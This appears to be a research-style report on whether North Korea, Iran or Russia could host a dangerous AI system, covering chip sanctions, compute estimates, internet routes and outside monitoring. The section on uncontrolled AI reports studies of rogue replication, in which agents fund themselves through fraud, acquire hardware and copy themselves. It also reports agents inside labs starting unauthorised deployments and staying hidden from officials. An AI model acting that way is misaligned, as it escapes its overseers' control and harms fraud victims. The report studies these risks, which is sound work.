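# AI computing and internet links in North Korea, Iran and Russia

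## Sanctions, AI chips and internet routes

North Korea, Iran and Russia are among the most heavily sanctioned states in the world. Foreign governments sanctioned North Korea for its nuclear tests, Iran for its nuclear program and Russia for its invasion of Ukraine. Most of the rules do not mention artificial intelligence, but they still restrict it. Modern AI systems run on specialized chips that a handful of foreign companies make, and they can be used to serve or attack people abroad only over network links that cross other countries' territory.

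That dependence matters for two questions in AI safety. The first is whether such a state could host a dangerous AI system, meaning a model able to do serious harm. The state might direct the system, someone else might misuse it, or it might run outside anyone's control. The second is to what extent outsiders could reach the machines it ran on.

A single answer is unlikely to fit all three countries. Russia has about 145 million people, technology companies with their own large data centers, and thousands of separately run networks with links across many borders. Iran has about 90 million people and a strong technical workforce, but the state routes foreign traffic through a few gateways it controls. North Korea has about 26 million people, nearly all without access to the global internet. It has only one network of its own that outsiders can see.

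### Models, chips and levels of hosting

A trained AI model is a file of numbers called weights. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model. Training produces the weights by repeatedly adjusting them against a huge body of data. Inference is running the finished model to get answers or actions, and one copy needs only a tiny fraction of the hardware that training does. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. Governments cannot use export rules to recall these open-weight models once copies have spread.

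Training and inference both consist mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers. An accelerator (also called an AI chip or GPU) is a processor that does thousands of these multiplications at once. Accelerators are usually compared with Nvidia's H100, which has been on sale since 2022.

"Hosting" a model can therefore mean four different things. Storing the weights takes a disk. Running a few copies takes a server or two with accelerators. Running thousands of copies at once takes a data center with enough power, and training a frontier model, one that rivals the world's best, takes a very large data center for months. Chip controls barely affect storage but matter more at each later level, since a smuggler who can deliver ten servers may be unable to deliver ten thousand.

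### Why so few companies make accelerators

Nvidia leads the market for AI chips, followed by AMD and Google. None of them manufactures its own chips. TSMC of Taiwan makes nearly all the leading designs, using lithography machines that only ASML of the Netherlands can build. The fast memory beside each processor comes from SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron. All these firms are based in the United States or in places that cooperate with it. The United States also applies its export controls to certain goods made abroad with US technology, under its "foreign direct product" rules.

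China is the main alternative source of chips. Huawei designs accelerators that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC produces in limited numbers, and each chip is slower than Nvidia's best. China also holds a large stock of Nvidia hardware, some of it imported legally. In January 2026 the US began reviewing license applications to sell Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips to Chinese buyers case by case instead of presuming denial, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. The conditions include independent testing in the US and safeguards against remote access. China has not joined the Western controls on Russia, so a trader in Shenzhen who resells a server to Moscow risks American penalties more than Chinese ones.

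### Selling chips

Sanctions and export controls differ in whom they bind as well as in what they forbid. A binding Security Council resolution binds every UN member, including China. US export controls, administered by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), continue to apply to an item when it changes hands. Treasury sanctions apply to Americans and American companies wherever they are, and cover services and money as well as goods.

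North Korea faces the most straightforward ban. Paragraph 7 of the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2397* (2017) orders all member states to stop the direct or indirect supply of "all industrial machinery (HS codes 84 and 85)". Those codes are chapters of the world customs code that cover computers and integrated circuits as well as lathes and generators. NK News' *Resolution 2397 bans N. Korea from buying all machinery, electronics, vehicles* interprets the paragraph the same way. The paragraph exempts only spare parts for a short list of passenger aircraft. The US also requires a license for every item under its jurisdiction sent to North Korea, except food and basic medicine, according to BIS's *North Korea export controls*.

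No UN resolution restricts sales to Russia, which can veto one. The controls come from the US and its allies. The first American rule after the invasion, BIS's *Implementation of Sanctions Against Russia Under the Export Administration Regulations* (2022), required licenses for items in seven categories of the Commerce Control List, including electronics, computers and telecommunications. As of 20 July 2026, *§ 746.8 Sanctions against Russia and Belarus*, in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, requires a license for anything with a classification number on the list, including fairly ordinary computers, and for many foreign-made products. BIS's policy is to deny most applications, with exceptions for such things as humanitarian goods and flight safety. A coalition of allied countries has promised substantially similar controls, and the EU extended its own ban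 on microelectronics in October 2025, according to The Moscow Times' *EU Unveils Sweeping Sanctions Targeting Russian Energy, Banks and Crypto* (2025). Russia has responded by legalizing "parallel import", which means importing goods without the maker's consent.

Iran falls between the other two. The 2015 nuclear deal lifted UN sanctions but let its parties restore them, and France, Germany and Britain began doing so in August 2025. Six older resolutions came back into effect at midnight GMT on 28 September, according to a UN notice reported in AKP's *UN confirms reactivation of sanctions on Iran* (2025). They are much narrower than the North Korean ban. Apart from arms, their trade limits cover items with nuclear or missile applications, according to Nichols's *UN Arms Embargo, Other Sanctions Reimposed on Iran Over Nuclear Programme* (2025). A rack of accelerators for a university is therefore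 not obviously covered. Russia and China do not accept that the restoration was lawful. The EU's parallel measures go further, covering dual-use goods (civilian items with military uses) and related technical help, brokering and finance, according to Covington's *Reimposition of UN Mandated Sanctions Against Iran* (2025).

The American embargo is the broadest restriction on Iran. The eCFR's *§ 560.204* forbids US persons to supply any goods, technology or services to Iran, including through a third country if they have reason to know that Iran is the final destination. Separate Commerce Department rules cover certain foreign-made products.

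### Renting computing instead

A company that cannot import an accelerator may still be able to rent one in a data center. The US ban on services to Iran bars US providers from renting accelerators to Iranian companies, and a 2016 executive order does the same for North Korea.

A US Treasury order in force since 12 September 2024 bans supplying Russia with IT consultancy and design services, and with support and cloud services for two classes of software: programs for managing enterprises, and programs for design and manufacturing. Cleary Gottlieb's *U.S., UK and EU Sanctions Alignment* (2024) sets out the terms, which leave a gap: they do not list renting bare accelerators to a Russian firm that is not itself under sanctions. OFAC (2024), the Treasury office in charge, stated that it did not aim to stop all IT services to Russia.

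Since 25 November 2025, the EU has barred its companies from giving the Russian government, or any entity established in Russia, access to hosted AI models, platforms for training or running models, or rented GPUs. The ban does not cover private individuals. It also exempts companies incorporated outside Russia, even Russian-owned ones, provided the service does not in fact benefit a parent company in Russia. Providers would have to establish this themselves, and a shell company may try to hide that its parent benefits.

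The newest measure, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), dates from 19 November 2026. It requires a license for advanced chips bound for any data center, anywhere in the world, that the exporter knows will supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. China is the main target, but the group also includes North Korea, Iran and Russia. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", or roughly 760 H100s. This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Data centers already above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a license. A customer who rents a few dozen accelerators is far below the threshold and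 would be subject only to the older rules on services.

The same rule formally deletes the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the US never enforced, along with an export classification for model weights.

### Paying for it

Financial restrictions work more slowly, by making each purchase harder to pay for. The 2017 resolution on North Korea added names to an asset freeze and gave member states two years to send home North Koreans earning income abroad, because their wages helped fund the weapons programs. The restored resolutions on Iran include one from 2010 that limits financial services linked to nuclear and missile work, Iran International noted. The EU's July 2026 package brought the number of Russian banks under transaction bans to more than 100, according to *EU adopts 21st package of sanctions against Russia*, and cut them off from the messaging services that banks use to send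 each other payment instructions. It also targeted cryptocurrency operators, which offer an obvious way around the banks.

A memorandum between Iran and the US in June 2026 ended more than three months of war and opened 60 days of negotiation, but the Security Council was deeply divided over the restored UN sanctions, according to Arab News' *UN sanctions loom over US-Iran peace deal* (2026). US officials told AP that the text would waive American sanctions without permanently ending them (*US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions*, 2026). A 60-day waiver began on 22 June and would have expired on 21 August unless renewed. It covered oil sanctions, according to the headline of Gulf Times' *After first talks US waives oil sanctions against Iran* (2026).

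The general embargo was still in the regulations on 16 July, midway through the waiver. It applies "except as otherwise authorized", so the text alone does not rule out a license for a particular trade. Permission to sell oil would give Tehran more money to spend on accelerators, but American companies still could not sell them to Iran.

### How a country joins the internet

Most international internet traffic travels through fiber-optic cables, on the seabed or overland beside railways and pipelines. Satellites carry a small share. To connect by cable, a network operator needs a fiber link to a network across the border and an agreement with the company that runs that network.

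The internet consists of tens of thousands of autonomous systems, each a network with its own number and routing policy. They exchange routes through the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), without a central map. Each system announces to its neighbors which blocks of addresses it can reach. The neighbors add their own numbers and pass the announcement on, so a distant router receives a list of the networks leading to the destination. A small network usually buys transit from a larger one, which carries the small network's traffic to and from the rest of the internet and spreads its announcements.

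Suppose a user in Lisbon sends a request to a server in a country with a single provider, numbered AS64500, which buys transit from one foreign company, AS64501. The user's computer splits the request into packets and writes the server's address on each. A router at the Lisbon internet company looks up the address block in its table, which lists network paths rather than physical locations. It finds a path that ends "64501, 64500" and passes the packet to the next network on that path. One or two large carriers move it across Europe and Asia to AS64501, which sends it over the border fiber to AS64500, whose routers deliver it to the right building. The reply may take a different path elsewhere, but it has to cross the same border link.

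The operator of AS64501 can therefore see how much traffic passes and between which addresses, though encryption hides the content. If it stops passing on the provider's announcements, routers elsewhere drop the path, usually within minutes, and packets from Lisbon can no longer reach the provider.

A server cut off from international transit keeps running, and people inside the country can still use it. Cutting transit would hurt an AI system that has to act abroad, for example by breaking into foreign networks, but would do little to one that designs weapons for its own government. Satellite terminals or staff stationed in another country might restore some access. To cut off a country with dozens of transit links, such as Russia, outsiders would have to close all of them.

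### Four means of reaching a site

Outsiders can get at a computing site by observation, by pressure on its suppliers and transit providers, by cyber operations or by physical force.

Observation comes first because the other three need a target. Satellites can pick out large buildings, cooling equipment and power lines, and network measurements show which internet addresses respond and what path the traffic takes. Customs records sometimes reveal the hardware. A big training site is hard to hide from all of these at once, but a few servers in an office basement are easy to hide.

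Sanctions pressure works through third parties. A chip distributor or bank may drop a customer to keep its access to the American market, and an internet transit provider may drop one if its own government insists. A Chinese state carrier has little reason to cut off a country that Beijing wants to keep connected. Pressure also works slowly, and machines already in place keep running until they need parts.

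Cyber operations can copy data, wipe disks or knock a network offline without anyone crossing a border, but they need access to the target's systems. Disconnecting a site from the internet makes access harder but not impossible. The Stuxnet worm damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, which had no internet connection. Site operators with good backups can often recover from an attack, sometimes in days.

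Physical attacks, from sabotage to missiles, destroy the hardware, and in 2026 they hit data centers in both Russia and Iran. The risk of escalation is much higher with Russia and North Korea, which have nuclear weapons, than with Iran, which does not. A strike does not remove copies of a model's weights stored elsewhere, and restoring the model from a spare disk takes hours once there is a machine to run it on. Replacing a large stock of accelerators under sanctions could take years.

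## How much computing a dangerous AI system would need

The hardware a model requires depends on its size and on how many copies its operator wants to run. Simple arithmetic gives a usable estimate for each level of hosting, which can be compared with the accelerators that North Korea, Iran and Russia own.

There is no agreed line between dangerous and harmless models. The strongest open-weight models of late 2026 are a sensible test case because they are the easiest capable models to obtain. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, reports in its *Data Insights* series that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six to seven months in hacking ability. A stolen closed model might need similar hardware, since Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, in *AgentX* (2026), put Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5 in the same size range as the largest open model.

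### Memory for one copy

An accelerator works fast only on numbers held in its own memory, so operators try to keep the whole model there. The formula is:

memory = parameters × bytes per parameter + working memory

Each parameter is a single weight, which takes one byte when stored as an 8-bit number and half a byte when stored as a 4-bit number. Rounding the weights to fewer bits makes the model somewhat less accurate, though developers can train a model to tolerate the rounding. The working memory mostly holds the model's record of the text it is handling and grows with the length of each session.

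A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 1 TB of memory at 8 bits and 0.5 TB at 4 bits. A server with eight 80 GB H100s has 640 GB, which is too little for the 8-bit version but fits the 4-bit version with 140 GB left for working memory. The server draws about 10 kW at full load, roughly as much as an electric shower.

Model files tend to be somewhat larger than the formula's estimate, because developers keep parts of a model at higher precision. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) noted that one 4-bit version of Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter Chinese model, was 658 GB. That is slightly too big for the server, so the server's operator would have to compress the model further or find chips with more memory.

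Most large models now use a "mixture of experts" design. They contain many sub-networks but use only a few for each token, the word fragment a model reads or writes in one step. All the parameters must be in memory, but only the "active" ones are used to process each token. The table gives the sizes of six leading open-weight models from *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)* by the testing company Artificial Analysis, in the company's ranking order.

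| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Weights at 4 bits | 80 GB chips for one copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI) | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 1,400 GB | 21 |
| Hy4 (Tencent) | 774 billion | 50 billion | 387 GB | 6 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 552 billion | 16 billion | 276 GB | 5 |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | 753 billion | 40 billion | 377 GB | 6 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro (Xiaomi) | 1 trillion | 42 billion | 500 GB | 8 |
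| Qwen3.8 (Alibaba) | 2.4 trillion | 95 billion | 1,200 GB | 18 |

The last two columns are calculations. The chip counts allow for 20% more memory than the weights take up. vLLM is a popular program for running models, and its setup guide *Kimi-K3* (2026) uses the same margin. The guide estimates that Kimi K3, which is the same size as K3.1 Pro, needs at least 1,680 GB of memory.

Four of the six models fit on one server of eight 80 GB chips, including GLM-5.3, which Epoch AI rates as the best open-weight model for hacking. *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (People's Daily Online, 2026) describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as the largest open model in the world. It would need three such servers, or two with newer H200 chips, which have 141 GB each, and it might not run well on them. Quilici and colleagues found that chips of the H100 and H200 generation handled long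 agent sessions on Kimi K3 poorly, partly because engineers had not tuned the software for older hardware.

### Gaming cards and desktop computers

Gaming cards with 8 GB of memory are cheap and plentiful, but a trillion-parameter model stored at 4 bits per parameter would fill 63 of them, not counting working memory. It would take 80 cards to match the H100 server's 640 GB, and 210 to hold Kimi K3.1 Pro.

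Getting so many cards to work together is difficult. An operator can split every layer of the model across all of them so that they run at the same time, but then they have to exchange results at every layer. H100s in a server do this over links that carry hundreds of gigabytes a second. Gaming cards have to use the much slower slots they plug into, and even slower cables when they are in different computers.

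Alternatively, each card could hold a few layers and pass the token to the next card in line. That needs little traffic between cards, but each card has to wait for the one before it. MiMo-V2.6-Pro has 42 billion active parameters, so producing one token means reading about 21 GB of weights. If each card reads 250 GB a second, a token takes at least 84 milliseconds to pass through the whole line, which limits a single session to about 12 tokens a second. Eight H100s reading in parallel could in principle read the same weights in under a millisecond. Running many sessions at once would keep more of the gaming cards busy, but each session needs working memory, and the cards have almost none to spare. The 80 cards would also draw about 12 kW at 150 watts each, and a single failure would stop the whole line.

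A few desktop computers with very large memories do better. Willison reported that Awni Hannun, who develops Apple's machine-learning software, ran Kimi K2 Thinking on two Mac Studios with 512 GB of memory each. It produced about 15 tokens a second, or about 40,000 words an hour. Running one slow copy therefore does not require a data-center accelerator.

### A thousand agents at once

An AI agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. An operator who wanted to break into many networks at once would need many agents, but these could share a copy of the weights, because the chips can read the weights once and apply them to a batch of sessions.

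The number of agents per chip therefore has to come from measurement. For Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026), the company replayed recorded coding sessions of up to 200 turns, adding simultaneous agents until the hardware missed a speed target. The model was DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active. With a target of 30 tokens a second for each agent, an H200 could serve 1.4 agents and the much newer GB300 could serve 57.5, according to Nvidia, which makes both. A thousand agents would then need:

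1,000 ÷ 1.4 ≈ 714 H200s, or 90 servers

1,000 ÷ 57.5 ≈ 18 GB300s, or a quarter of one 72-chip rack

The 90 servers would draw about 900 kW, and cooling would bring the site above 1 MW. The quarter-rack would draw about 35 kW. (The benchmark's own power figures are lower, at 385 kW and 16 kW, because they count only the accelerators.)

H200s can probably perform better than this figure suggests. Nvidia tuned the GB300 setup itself, whereas Artificial Analysis configured the H200s and warned that they might have more room for improvement. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash would need fewer chips than V4 Pro because it has a third as many active parameters, while Kimi K3.1 Pro would need more because it has twice as many as V4 Pro.

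Much of the gap comes from memory. *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, compared two recent eight-chip servers running the same model. The B300 server has 50% more memory than the B200 server but could hold nearly twice as much session text, 43 million tokens against 22 million. The model's weights take up the same amount of space on both, so all of the extra memory goes to sessions. SemiAnalysis ran 384 sessions at once on the B300 server, which suggests that three such servers could run a thousand. The H200 could serve a few users but fell behind with many because it lacked memory.

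This makes chip counts a poor guide to what a country can do, and peak speed is not much better. About 760 H100s reach the American licensing threshold for remote access. The same number of H200s, which have the same peak speed, could serve roughly 1,000 agents. About 200 GB300s also reach the threshold, but at the measured rate they could serve more than 10,000 agents.

### Moving the weights

The time to send a model over a network is its size in bits divided by the speed of the link. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits:

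at 100 Mbit/s: 8,000,000 Mbit ÷ 100 = 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours

at 1 Gbit/s: 8,000 Gbit ÷ 1 = 8,000 seconds, or about 2 hours and 13 minutes

A 4-bit copy of a trillion-parameter model takes half as long. Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 1.4 TB, would take 31 hours on the slower link and about 3 on the faster one. Other users would slow the download and a broken connection would interrupt it, but it can resume where it stopped. A courier could also carry the file across a border on a pocket-sized drive.

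Agents need even less internet capacity once the model is running inside the country. A token is about four bytes of text, so a thousand agents each writing 30 tokens a second produce about 120 kilobytes a second, or 1 Mbit/s. Web pages and stolen files could add far more traffic, but a slow connection would not by itself prevent a state from importing a model or using it against targets abroad.

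### Training a new model

Researchers measure training in FLOP, single additions or multiplications:

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilization × time

The largest known training run produced Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, and used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI. An H100 chip has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second at the 16-bit precision common in training. Chips often achieve only around 40% of their peak speed, a share called utilization, because they spend time waiting for data. At that rate, one H100 performs about 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP in 100 days. Repeating the Grok 4 run in 100 days would therefore take about 145,000 H100s, drawing about 180 MW before cooling, while 1,000 H100s would need about 40 years.

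The leading companies have probably gone well beyond that. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute has grown by a factor of about five each year since 2020. If that trend continued after Grok 4, the largest training run of late 2026 would be about ten times bigger than Grok 4's.

A less ambitious model would need less computing. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute, in FLOP, as six times the number of active parameters times the number of training tokens. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer trained a model with Kimi K3's 104 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens. That would take 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 5,400 H100s running for 100 days. Better methods reduce the requirement further. Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), gives an improvement of about 2.5 times in scaling efficiency over Kimi K2. The training estimate leaves out failed runs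 and experiments, and the developer would also need engineers who can keep thousands of chips working together. A state that only wants a capable model has little reason to train one while it can download one.

### The world's supply of AI computing

According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, by January 2026 the world had AI chips with the combined peak performance of more than 15 million H100s, and the chips alone would draw over 10 GW. The 714 H200s needed for a thousand agents are about one part in 20,000 of that stock, and repeating the Grok 4 training run would use about 1% of it.

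The largest AI data center in September 2026 was Colossus 2 in Tennessee, with about 946 MW of IT power, the electrical capacity needed for the computing hardware alone. By November, Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle campus had overtaken it with about 1,037 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). For comparison, San Diego uses about 800 MW on average. Epoch AI estimates the data centers' capacity from satellite images, permits and company statements, and expects about 80% of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

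Some chips do more computing per watt than others, so a data center with more power does not always have more computing capacity. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimated that Colossus 2 still led by computing capacity in November and that Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia had 7% as much.

World computing capacity is also growing quickly. Epoch AI found that the computing power added each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. The capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing power in general. A sanctioned country with a fixed stock of chips therefore falls further behind in total computing power every year. Its chips can still run the models it already has as well as before, and software improvements may let it run more agents.

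Epoch AI's database mostly covers sites that will reach 100 MW or more, with a lower threshold outside the United States. A 1 MW site running a thousand agents would be far too small to stand out in such a survey.

### Could an uncontrolled AI obtain the hardware?

So far this section has assumed that a government or some other group of people operates the AI. Researchers disagree about whether an AI acting on its own could get enough hardware and keep it. METR (2024), a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, examined "rogue replication", in which AI agents outside human control earn money, acquire hardware and run more copies of themselves. It found no decisive barrier to such agents growing to the equivalent of thousands or even millions of human workers.

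METR dropped its expectation that money would be an obstacle after finding that 5% of the market for business email scams, in which fraudsters pose as a colleague or supplier to redirect payments, would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. It also concluded that agents without a legal identity would have many ways to get GPUs, although it had expected them to struggle.

Some rough numbers show how much depends on the second conclusion. Suppose an H200 rents for $3 an hour, or about $26,000 a year. An income of $200 million would then rent about 7,600 of them, enough for some 10,700 agents at the measured serving rate. If GB300s cost twice as much, the same money would support about 220,000 agents. So the money is enough for thousands of agents on either chip, but a much larger population depends on access to the newest hardware, which sellers watch most closely. (How many agents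 equal one human worker is a separate uncertainty.)

Skeptics mostly accept that AI agents could commit profitable crimes, but doubt that the agents could spend the proceeds on computing for long. Because there are so few chipmakers and cloud providers, governments could require sellers to check their customers. Controls on new chips would tighten while the agents' existing chips aged. Growth would also make the agents easier to detect, because more agents leave more traces and need bigger sites. On this view, shutting down every copy might be very hard, but keeping the total small compared with legitimate users would be feasible.

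The skeptics' case is strong against the largest populations of agents METR considered but weak against the smallest. A few hundred agents could run on a handful of new servers in an ordinary building, and that seems hard to rule out. A million agents would need about 714,000 H200s, nearly 5% of the world's stock in early 2026, and would draw almost as much power as Colossus 2. On GB300s, they would need about 17,400 chips and 33 MW. That is much easier to supply, but the chips would still be difficult to buy and run unnoticed unless the agents spread them over many sites. Each new generation of chips also lets a small site run more agents.

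Later work has looked at a shorter route to hardware, in which an AI inside a leading company tries to use some of the accelerators already around it without permission. METR studied this possibility at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026, and concluded in its *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026) that agents there plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments. The suggested motive is that developers reward models for solving problems by whatever means they can find, and extra computing often helps, as 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* explains. Some models have also copied themselves to other machines in controlled tests.

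A dangerous AI system could be harder for foreigners to shut down in a sanctioned state than on a commercial cloud, because local police might ignore foreign complaints and no American company could close the account. But the system would have only the accelerators that the state could spare, and North Korea, Iran and Russia each have far fewer than a large cloud company. Local officials could also switch the machines off, so an AI outside everyone's control would have to stay hidden from them or make itself useful to them.

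## How outsiders map data centers and network links in closed states

North Korea, Iran and Russia do not publish full maps of their cables or lists of their AI chips. Outsiders rely on indirect evidence such as routing records, replies from remote machines, rooftop cooling equipment, trade data, and disclosures by officials or insiders. Methods that reveal a lot about networks reveal little about chips, and vice versa.

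### Measuring networks from outside

Some network operators pass the BGP announcements they receive to public collectors, which archive them with exact times. Anyone can then look up when a network appeared, which neighbors carried its traffic and when it dropped out. Aben, a data scientist at the RIPE NCC, which allocates internet addresses in Europe and the Middle East, did this for North Korea in August 2015. *The Internet in North Korea* reports 1,024 addresses, all belonging to one organization, Star Joint Venture, and a single foreign neighbor, China Unicom. The records could not show whether that connection used one cable or several, or how much traffic it could carry.

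A traceroute tests the path directly. It sends packets that expire after one router, then two, and so on, and the router where a packet expires usually returns an error message with its own address. The delay also sets a maximum distance to the router. Light in fiber covers about 200 km per millisecond, so a reply that arrives 10 milliseconds after the packet was sent cannot have come from more than 1,000 km away. Some routers never reply, though, and traffic may return by another path.

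The two methods can disagree, so a country that disappears from BGP is not necessarily cut off. During one outage in August 2015, BGP showed North Korea offline, yet 20–35% of test queries to its two domain-name servers got answers. Traceroutes showed that several foreign networks could still reach the servers. Aben suggested that the traffic was using routes that BGP collectors could not detect, or that someone was running fake copies of the servers.

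Registration records are another source of error. Researchers had found addresses in Chinese blocks that were listed as used by North Korea's state telecom company. Aben looked for more such addresses by comparing outages, and found two Chinese blocks that went offline at nearly the same time as North Korea's on 20 August. They did not follow North Korea's pattern in the outage ten days earlier, so the match could have been a coincidence.

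An address scan sends a connection request to every address in a block and records which machines answer and what software they run. It misses anything behind a firewall or on a domestic network, and a machine that answers may be an ordinary web server with no accelerators. Analysts can also study outgoing traffic. Recorded Future's *How North Korea Revolutionized the Internet as a Tool for Rogue Regimes* (2020) combined traffic data with routing tables and location databases to study how the country's leaders used the internet in 2019. Location databases rely heavily on registration records, so they can contain the same errors as those records.

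These methods are a poor way to find AI clusters. The chips in a training cluster exchange data over an internal network, and a thousand agents writing text need only about 1 Mbit/s of outside capacity.

### Trade records, papers, broadcasts and leaks

Customs records can reveal hardware before anyone installs it. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) proposes using them to follow key components. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds the records of data-center suppliers, since a site needs many specialized parts besides chips. But smugglers mislabel goods and ship them through third countries, so the error can be very large. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) used indictments and press investigations to find evidence that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled to China by the end of 2025, but its 90% range for the true total runs from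 290,000 to 1.6 million. A smaller buyer might leave only two or three known cases, too few for this kind of estimate.

Scientific papers sometimes name the processor the researchers used. This is good evidence that they had access to one, but a paper rarely shows who owned it, where it was or how many others there were.

State television occasionally reveals a network that outsiders cannot measure. In October 2018, a North Korean broadcast about a new tablet mentioned a wireless data service called Mirae on a street in central Pyongyang. The Stimson Center, an American research institute, noted that North Korean media had not mentioned outdoor Wi-Fi before. The service reaches only the domestic intranet, so a foreign scan would not have found it.

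Announcements also tend to overstate construction progress. In April 2025 the Emirati company Khazna announced that it had completed the steel structures of its Ajman data center. Satellite images in the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* show that the foundations were unfinished that month and that the steelwork was still nearing completion in August. A government that wants to look technologically advanced has at least as much reason to exaggerate as a company seeking customers.

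Leaked documents and defectors can provide details that the other methods miss, such as an address or a chip count. But they surface by chance, their information goes out of date, and the documents may be forged. Small sites also employ few people who could talk.

### Retracing North Korea's fiber network

In late 2025 a writer called Nick published a reconstruction of North Korea's fiber network based on dated cable announcements. Developing Telecoms' *Chart of darkness* describes much of what foreigners know about the country's telecoms as guesswork. Public records are still good enough to draw a rough map and to separate what has been observed from what is guessed.

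The oldest part of North Korea's network is the domestic backbone, which *Beyond Pyongyang* (2026), from the Stimson Center's North Korea project, 38 North, dates to the early 1990s. That establishes that a national cable exists, but not where it runs. A mapmaker would probably guess, from how other countries build, that it follows railways and main roads, where crews can dig and make repairs most easily.

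Mobile coverage is a second clue to where fiber cables run. North Korea's state telecom company launched the Koryolink mobile network with Egypt's Orascom in 2008. 38 North's *North Korean Cellular Coverage in 2026* (2026) found that coverage had grown since late 2022 and that the country now had 4G. Each mast has to pass its traffic to the rest of the network, and fast data service makes fiber more likely. Mappers can therefore reasonably draw a cable along an unbroken strip of coverage between two cities. This is weak evidence, because microwave dishes can also carry the traffic and operators put masts along main roads anyway to reach customers.

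North Korea's best-documented network link is the one to Russia. The Russian carrier TransTelekom told IBTimes UK that its network interface with North Korea rested on a 2009 agreement (*Russia boosts North Korea's internet as US ramps up pressure on Pyongyang*), and the company's map showed a line to the border. But BGP routing data showed no route through TransTelekom until 09:07:51 UTC on 1 October 2017, according to CircleID's *Russia Appears to Have Begun Providing an Internet Connection to North Korea* (2017). A map based on the agreement would include the link eight years earlier than one based on BGP. Both could be right, since a cable can lie unused or carry private traffic for years before anyone announces a public internet route over it.

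The 2017 route also implies a working path from Star Joint Venture's routers to the Russian border. That path could plausibly follow the east-coast railway through Hamhung and Chongjin, but no observation confirms this. Traceroutes would not confirm it either, because a 100 km detour adds only about one millisecond to the round trip, which ordinary variation can hide.

Outsiders have observed the route through TransTelekom, but they rely on the company's word for the cable at the border. The existence of North Korea's backbone is well reported, but almost every line drawn between two of its cities is an inference. The number of fibers and their capacity are unknown.

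### Estimating a data center's power from orbit

Satellite images show a data center's cooling better than its computing. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, three features together distinguish a modern AI data center from a warehouse or factory: cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Analysts identify the type of cooling, count the units and measure the fans. A statistical model, fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, then gives the heat each unit can remove:

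IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

One of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model gives the towers a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to about 212 MW of cooling. Some of this capacity removes heat from power supplies and lighting. Epoch AI assumes a Google site's peak power draw is 1.2 times its IT power, so the building's IT power should be between 175 and 210 MW.

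Few estimates can be checked this well. Product specifications suggest that the true cooling capacity could be half or double the model's estimate, though the model's results were between 77% and 118% of other estimates where Epoch AI had them for comparison. Misidentifying the equipment can cause larger errors. Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and got an impossible estimate of 1.5 GW. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans, yet can hold tens of thousands of chips.

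Estimating the number of chips in a data center from its power use requires knowing which chips it contains. Epoch AI usually infers this from the owner's recent purchases, but smuggled hardware has no comparable purchase records. At the serving rates in Artificial Analysis' benchmark, running the same number of agents takes about 26 times as much power on H200s as on GB300s, so even a perfect power reading would leave the number of agents uncertain by that factor.

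Analysts also have to know where to look. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that they could reliably find even very large data centers from images alone. Epoch AI read that a group of Amazon sites was in Madison County, Mississippi, then found them by spotting freshly cleared land and matching the buildings to a known Amazon site in Indiana. As of 3 December 2026, it estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. Most sites in the database are in the United States, where permits are often online.

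Thermal images could help show whether a known site is running. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, can resolve details of about 3.5 meters. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that a data center may stay in a narrow temperature range all day because its chips run constantly. A cold store or a telephone exchange may also stay in a narrow temperature range.

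### A single server room

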